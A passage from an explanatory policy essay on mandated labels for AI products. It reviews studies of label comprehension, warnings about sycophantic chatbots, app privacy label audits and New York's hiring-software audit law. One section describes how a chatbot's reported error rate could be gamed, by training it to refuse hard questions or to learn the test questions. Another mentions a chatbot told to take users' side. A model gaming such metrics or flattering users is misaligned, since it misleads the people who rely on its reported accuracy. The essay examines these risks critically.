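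One interviewee called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true." Interviewees disagreed about how to establish that. Some would accept a developer's own certificate, while others wanted one from an outside body. Another interviewee praised the label for letting him decide immediately. A quick decision is useful as long as the label includes the information that matters.

These readers were also unusually well informed. Eleven of the 16 described themselves as AI engineers or experts, only one was a beginner, and all had at least some understanding of AI.

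For ordinary people's wishes, the best source is *Building Trust* (2026), a study of labels for AI in health care. In 2024 its researchers held five online sessions with 159 Michigan residents, each lasting five and a half hours, with presentations and small-group discussions. Afterward, each participant had 21 points to divide among ten things a label might cover. These received the most:

| What participants wanted to know | Points |
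|---|---|
| How the tool protects their privacy | 500 |
| Whether it works for all patients, whatever their sex, race, age or disability | 439 |
| Whether it meets industry standards for safety and effectiveness | 432 |
| How their doctors use it in their care | 422 |
| Whether it improves health | 410 |

An even split would have given each item about 334 points, so privacy was clearly the top concern but far from the only one. A Drug Facts label has no heading for privacy because drugs don't collect data.

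Many participants gave less weight to safety because they assumed somebody would check it thoroughly before a hospital used the tool. That assumption would be fair for a medicine but is not for many AI tools, and an official-looking label could make the mistake more common.

The researchers chose the ten items in advance, and participants had hours of teaching that hospital patients will not get. The votes are a good guide to what people want to know, but the study did not test whether people would understand a label with that information.

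### When understanding lowers trust

Many people who propose AI labels hope they will increase trust, but a label that works should lower trust in a flawed system. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies with 818 non-experts on graphics that explain a model's decision about a loan, for example by showing how much the applicant's age counted toward a refusal.

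The researchers tested understanding with questions that had right answers, such as whether the model would approve the loan and which fact about the applicant mattered most. They separately asked how well people felt they understood, whether they thought the model was fair, and how far they would trust it to decide on loans for themselves and others.

The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. To test whether better understanding caused the lower trust, Kaufman and colleagues redesigned the graphics. Clearer designs improved understanding, made the bias more obvious and reduced trust.

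Trust recovered by 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) when the model became fairer. But it also rose by 0.19 standard deviations when a design change made people notice less bias in a model that was just as biased. People's scores on the test of understanding hardly changed. A company that judged its label by customers' trust could therefore choose the design that hid the bias, and its customers would still pass a simple comprehension test.

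These graphics explain single decisions, whereas a label describes a whole product, so the effects of a label may differ in size. The reason for the loss of trust probably still applies, since a reader who learns about a serious fault has good grounds to trust the product less.

### Choosing an AI system

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels improve choices, using a task in which some choices were better than others. In each of 30 rounds, the 330 participants judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review that might be fake. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers.

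Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, while others saw no information. All the good systems had high scores, but a third of the bad ones were deliberately given high scores too, just as a real model can do well on a benchmark and badly in a new setting.

The table shows how often people who used an AI picked a bad one. The last column is the result they would get by avoiding low scores and picking at random from the rest.

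| Bad systems among the ten | No label | Accuracy score | Random pick among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

People used the score well when at least four of the ten systems were sound. Most of their remaining mistakes came from what the score left out, and a clearer layout would not have prevented them.

When nine of the ten systems were bad, the sensible choice was to use none of them. Even a system with a high score had only a one-in-four chance of being good, so on average it would be right about 34% of the time, while the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Yet participants who saw no label or only the accuracy score handed over about a third of their decisions. They had not been told how many systems were bad and had to work it out from their results. A "do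 not use" warning would have helped them more than a score for comparing the ten systems.

Another 30 people saw the same nine bad systems and one good one, along with a second score, for data quality, that showed which one was good. They rarely picked a bad system, but they used the AI for only 57.7% of decisions, so they each missed out on about five correct answers. Drug companies also look for this kind of mistake, in which people who could benefit from a medicine decide against it.

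This is the closest AI equivalent to a self-selection study. But the products were imaginary, a mistake cost a few cents, and a good system was equally good for everyone, so participants didn't have to judge whether it suited them.

### Using it correctly

A warning might work better if it appears when the AI is likely to be wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this on 225 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews, sort satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, another had a simulated AI, and a third had the same AI plus a note on its accuracy whenever an item was of a kind it often got wrong.

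People who had the AI and the notes did better than people working alone in two of the three tasks. Overall, they did not do significantly better than people who had only the AI, but with only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The notes did help people tell apart two similar woodpeckers, a task where people who had only the AI tended to repeat its mistakes.

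The notes made no significant difference on hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks, even though they told people that the AI was right about only 20% of such reviews. A review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have helped more than the percentage, much as a drug label gives a dose instead of the trial results behind it.

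Seeing what an AI does may also influence people more than reading about it beforehand. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK different introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions. One introduction explained that blurring or rotating a photograph could change the AI's answer. This affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's real performance, but not their ratings of the system as a whole. Which 15 cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

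The study closest to a chatbot label is Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no banner or one of three, which stayed above the chat throughout:

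- a basic notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The basic notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. This is discouraging for laws that rely on such notices, though most participants probably already knew they were talking to a machine.

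The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. The largest effect was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55% of the time.

Neither warning reliably changed how sure people were after the conversation that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends. People can apparently accept that a chatbot flatters its users and still believe the flattering things it tells them.

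The study doesn't rule out a small benefit from the warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that would matter. For the shorter warning, the 95% range includes improvements of up to 0.19 standard deviations in how sure people were of being right and up to 0.17 in their willingness to make amends. But the banner was in view the whole time, so a label that people have to look for would probably do less.

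### Compared with the tests for drugs

Each of the three kinds of study that FDA can require for a drug has a rough counterpart in AI research.

| Drug study | Closest AI study | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Label comprehension | Kaufman and colleagues, on loan decisions | A label for the whole product, with a pass mark for each important message |
| Self-selection | Erlei and colleagues, on choosing among ten systems | Real products, and people who should not use them |
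| Actual use | Ibrahim and colleagues, on chatbot warnings | Weeks of ordinary use, and a record of what people did afterward |

No study appears to have given people a label for an AI product, let them use the product at home, and checked whether they followed the label. The chatbot experiment comes closest, but it covered one short conversation and relied on what people said they intended to do.

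Unlike drug companies, AI researchers often test a group that sees no label, so they can measure what the label adds. In FDA's naloxone study, everyone read the label, so the result shows how many people understood it but not how many would have known what to do without it.

Some AI labels could not go through a drug-style test. The question "Is it okay for John to take Drug X?" has a right answer because the label tells people with John's condition what to do. If a card lists an AI system's benefits and risks but leaves the decision to the reader, there is no right answer to check, which is why Bogucka and colleagues had to grade emails. A warning to ask a doctor before changing a medicine because of a chatbot's answer, however, could go through all three tests. Researchers could ask people what the warning means, see whether those who take medicines apply it to themselves, and then follow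 them for a month of normal use. Chat records would show what people asked, but researchers would have to contact them to find out whether they had called the doctor.

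## When does a mandated label bring compliance without understanding?

A labeling law can produce a lot of paperwork without making anyone better informed. It can fail in four ways, which need different remedies.

| What goes wrong | How it might look for a chatbot | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes nothing | The developer decides that the law does not cover its product | A clear rule on who must publish, and one public list of the forms |
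| The form is vague | "May sometimes make mistakes" | Fixed wording, or a required measurement |
| The form is false | The developer reports a safety test that it never ran | Someone outside the company who checks the product |
| The form is true, but nobody uses it | The correct error rate is on page 140 | A shorter form, better timing or a different reader |

Critics of mandated disclosure think nearly every such law fails in one of these ways. Many app privacy labels are wrong, and few New York City employers have published the audits that the city requires for hiring software. Food labels are the best evidence against this view. Manufacturers have changed recipes in response to them, which helps even shoppers who never read the labels.

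### The argument against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider found several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of three states. They reviewed studies of whether disclosures improve people's decisions and concluded that disclosures regularly fail to do so. They argue that lawmakers, companies and readers all have to do their part well, and rarely do. If each group succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of disclosures would work.

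Lawmakers often require disclosure after what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call a "trouble story", such as a family losing its house. The requirement costs the government little and doesn't regulate prices or products, so few people object. The Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit, passed the Senate 92–0. After the next trouble story, lawmakers add to the form, and hardly anyone presses them to shorten it. Drug labels have grown in a similar way, through warnings that nobody tested on consumers.

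Companies and institutions have to interpret disclosure rules and collect the information. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics every year. They must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so holding up five people at once counts as one robbery. One expert who audits these reports said she had never found a campus that complied completely. The reports give the number of crimes rather than the rate, which makes large colleges look dangerous. Colleges that encourage students to report crimes also look more dangerous as a result.

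A company that doesn't want to inform people can also choose flattering words. When health plans had to reveal how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen the doctors' behavior.

Readers receive far more disclosures than they can read, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. Their essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), gives the example of a mortgage form that a federal agency improved through experiments. The form did well in the laboratory, but a borrower completing a real loan receives at least 50 forms. FDA's label comprehension studies have the same limitation because they test one label at a time.

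Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that useless disclosures also do harm. They distract people from more important information, and they cost small companies proportionately more than large ones. A disclosure form can also protect the company that wrote it. Courts may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term that the company hid, but it is harder for them to refuse when the customer has signed a form disclosing the term. A chatbot developer might similarly answer an injured user by pointing to a warning that hardly anyone reads.

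In 2010 they wrote that mandated disclosure fails "regularly – though not inevitably", but in the 2015 essay they wrote that it "cannot be fixed". The evidence better supports the earlier claim. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a reply to their book on the subject, objects that they ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. Many of their examples also involve hard choices, such as picking a mortgage or a cancer treatment, which demand much more of the reader than a warning to stop taking a painkiller after 10 days.

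### App privacy labels

Privacy policies are an obvious candidate for a short label. *Toward the Cure of Privacy Policy Reading Phobia* (Pan, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) cites research finding that the policies of leading apps and websites average about 4,000 words, and that readers spend an average of 73 seconds on them.

Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and their colleagues designed a "privacy nutrition label" that put the main facts in a grid. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) reports that in tests, people found information faster and more accurately with the label than with other formats, and enjoyed reading it more. These tests could show whether people understood a privacy label, but not whether app developers would fill one in correctly.

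Apple began requiring privacy labels in its App Store in late 2020, and Google followed in 2022. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) points out that developers fill in Apple's labels by hand and that nothing connects their answers to the app's code. According to *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), developers also describe their own apps on Google Play, and nobody systematically compares those labels with what the apps do. Academic researchers have therefore done much of the checking. The table gives results from audits cited in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) and *PrivPRISM* (2026).

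| What researchers compared | Apps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple label and the data the app sent | 1,687 | 16% of apps sent data without declaring it |
| Apple label and the app's code and network traffic | 1,759 | 80% of apps that claimed to collect no data contained tracking software |
| Apple label and the app's privacy policy | 354,725 | Only 29.6% had both; 88% of those showed possible discrepancies |
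| Apple label and Google label for the same app | Over 100,000 | 60% were inconsistent |

The 16% is the most reliable of these figures, because the researchers recorded data leaving the apps. It may still be too low, since a test can miss data that an app sends only when someone uses a particular feature. The higher figures are less conclusive, because an app can contain tracking software without using it, and when a label disagrees with a privacy policy, the policy may be wrong. Two labels for the same app may also differ partly because Apple and Google ask different questions.

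Some of the errors are probably honest. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), a study of Google's labels for which researchers contacted more than 3,500 developers, found that some developers had declared too much as well as too little. A developer who wanted to deceive users would have no reason to declare too much. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) examined apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found 1,127 cases in which an app collected a type of data that its label didn't mention, and 658 in which the label specifically denied it. The denials mostly involved ready-made code from other companies, and developers may not fully understand what that code collects. Similarly, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may be unable to describe the model accurately even if it wants to.

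But developers also have a reason to leave things out of their labels. Research cited in *Honesty is the Best Policy* found that demand for an app falls when its label shows that it collects sensitive information. An honest developer may therefore lose customers to a competitor with a false label. The study that compared 1,759 apps before and after Apple introduced the labels concluded that the labels had not changed how apps used data.

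Apple and Google could do more about this than academics can, because they decide which apps their stores offer. They could record what data an app sends before accepting its label, and remove apps whose developers refuse to correct false labels.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool on them. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

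The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

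The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's definition, this means that the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision

Suppose two employers use identical software. The city law requires an audit of the first, which gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and the interview and work experience 30% each. The second gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and experience 30%, and doesn't need an audit as long as the score never overrules the other factors. An applicant can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employer the law covers. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes state bills that would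 cover employers who escape the city law by keeping human managers in the predominant role.

In late 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. This doesn't mean that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, while others may have decided that the law didn't apply to the way they used it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't apply to them. The researchers use "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law. (The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may differ.)

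Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below the 0.8 rule of thumb, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated it. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is partly because the maximum fine for breaking the law every day for a year is about $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more. The law requires employers to publish their audit results but doesn't protect them from the consequences, so those with the worst results have the most reason to withhold them.

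Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116 by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no public collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made the two hard to compare.

Many of these audits were incomplete because applicants had not given their sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 20 men and 20 women did not state their sex, and the tool selected 10 of these men but only 4 of the women. Including them, the tool selected 60 of 120 men and 46 of 120 women, so the true ratio is 0.77. The employer would have calculated the published ratio of 0.84 correctly, but it would not have shown the possible violation.

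For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But the 20 highest scores could still all belong to men, and an employer that interviews only the top 20 would then interview no women.

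The city agency responsible for the law did little to catch these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies. The agency had examined the same audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the agency.

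All 32 companies reviewed had published something, so an employer that published nothing ran less risk of a review. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, which it would need to catch employers that publish nothing.

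Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools in response to the law, even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. The law doesn't require an audit of human recruiters, who may be just as biased.

An AI labeling law could avoid the worst of New York's problems by using a test that outsiders can apply. The federal bill H.R. 8094 partly does this by covering models with more than 10 million monthly users. A company might dispute the count, but it couldn't escape the law by changing how it describes its decisions. Drug Facts has an even simpler test, because any shopper can see when the label is missing from a box of medicine.

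### When labels change the product

Ben-Shahar and Schneider focus on whether disclosure improves readers' decisions. Disclosure can also affect the company, which has to read its own label and may improve the product so that it has something better to print.

The best evidence comes from food labels. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* describes how American manufacturers substantially changed their recipes to reduce or remove trans fat after they had to start listing it in January 2006. Shoppers can benefit from that change even if they have never heard of trans fat.

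*Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a systematic review, covers 26 articles on whether front-of-package labels led companies to change their recipes. The articles most often reported reductions in sodium, sugar and calories. Two studies of labels that gave figures without interpreting them found no effect on recipes, while all but one of the articles on interpretive labels, such as red, amber and green "traffic lights", found some effect. This is probably because companies care more about avoiding a red light than a number few shoppers can judge. If AI companies respond in the same way, a printed error rate may do little unless someone also decides which rates count as bad.

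Labels also affect what people buy. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* uses estimates from a meta-analysis of earlier studies, in which traffic-light labels reduced the calories people bought in packaged food by 6.5%, and warning labels by 12.9%. The effect on their whole diet may be smaller. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research in which people cut down on one high-fat food, such as red meat, and ate more of another.

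They also warn that shoppers may have begun moving from high-fat to low-fat foods before the law required labels, partly because tastes were changing. If so, companies might have altered some recipes anyway. Some of the evidence on recipes comes from the companies themselves. In *Front-of-pack nutrition label stimulates healthier product development* (2010), Vyth, Steenhuis and colleagues asked Dutch manufacturers whether they had changed products to qualify for a health logo. Many said they had, particularly for soups and snacks, but only 39.5% replied, and those that had improved their recipes may have been more likely to respond.

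Warnings do not always change the product, either. New York City requires chain restaurants to put a warning icon beside very salty dishes. *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* cites an evaluation that found no reduction in the number of such dishes about a year later. Restaurants may need more than a year to change their menus.

### Tuning the model to the label

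A food company can't easily lower the trans fat figure on its label without removing trans fat, but an AI developer could improve a printed score in ways that do nothing for users.

Suppose a label must show how often a chatbot gives wrong answers to health questions. In a test of 1,000 questions, the chatbot answers them all and gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 6%. The developer could lower that rate by improving the chatbot's medical knowledge or by training it to refuse the 200 hardest questions. If 40 of the 60 wrong answers were among those 200, the chatbot would get 20 of its remaining 800 answers wrong, or 2.5%. The label would look much better, although the chatbot would not answer any question more accurately. Refusing might be right for questions about doses, but it would be a nuisance if the chatbot also refused ordinary questions it used to answer correctly. The label should therefore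 show refusals next to errors.

Developers could also train the model on the test questions, or very similar ones, which would raise the printed score more than the model's accuracy on new questions. *Null Compliance* discusses the general problem that a measurement becomes less reliable as people base more decisions on it. A school that depends on exam results may teach to the exam, and an employer worried about a ratio below 0.8 has a reason to aim for 0.81.

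An outside tester could make this kind of tuning harder by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. The tester would also have to test the same product that customers use, because a developer could otherwise submit a more careful version. But a label always draws attention to whatever it measures. *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration* criticizes a proposed American food label for basing healthfulness only on added sugar, saturated fat and sodium. A company could improve all three figures without adding any fiber. Similarly, a chatbot label with figures for health and finance might lead developers to neglect legal questions.

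### Labels for experts

Mandated disclosures can also help people other than the individual consumer, such as researchers, journalists and purchasing teams. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that advisers can help consumers but argue in their 2015 essay that advisers don't need disclosure laws to do their work.

Common Sense Media could test ChatGPT for Teens by using it, but outsiders can't learn everything about an AI product that way. For example, they can't easily find out how much a benchmark's questions overlap with a model's training data, and no company in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed this. New York's audits were poor guides for job seekers, but they gave Gerchick and colleagues enough information to show how missing data could hide possible discrimination.

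Expert readers will become more important if system cards become less honest, as some people concerned with AI safety expect. They argue that as models become more dangerous, a company that wants to call the risk low will have to mislead people more. Governments will also be more willing to intervene if a card reveals a serious danger, and a company in a close race will have more to lose from a delay, so it will have stronger reasons to withhold information from officials, the public and even its own staff. Companies may also base more of their claims on secret research, and outsiders may have less time to check a card before the model does damage.

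This is a prediction about incentives, and it doesn't show that any company has lied. The people writing a card may sincerely believe weak evidence. Some pressures also work the other way, because AI can help companies run more tests, and more outsiders will want to examine cards as the stakes rise. But some employers in New York withheld unfavorable audits, which suggests that the worry is reasonable. They had much less at stake than an AI company whose report could lead a government to block a model's release.

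Outside experts could check whether a card's conclusions follow from its evidence, and ask the people who designed each test what they think of the results. Developers could show transcripts and code to a trusted reviewer when they can't publish them. Critics should avoid treating a company that publishes a weak card more harshly than one that publishes nothing, because companies would learn not to publish.

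### When each side is right

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of mandated disclosure is most likely to be right when a company decides whether to publish, nobody checks the label against the product, and readers have to weigh complicated facts alone. Better design can't solve these problems. Kelley and Cranor's label was easy to use, but if the information on an easy label is false, it misleads people faster.

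The case for a mandated label is stronger when anyone can see that the label is missing, outsiders can measure what it describes, and the company can't improve the reported figure without improving the product. Trans fat labels meet all three conditions. App privacy labels meet the first two, but outside testing helps little when nobody with power over the developer acts on the results.

On a chatbot's label, a warning to ask a pharmacist before changing a medicine can work only if users notice and follow it, so it has to pass tests on ordinary people. An error rate, however, could help even if no user reads it, provided that an independent tester produces it and a regulator, a large customer or a competitor acts on a bad result in a way that hurts the developer.
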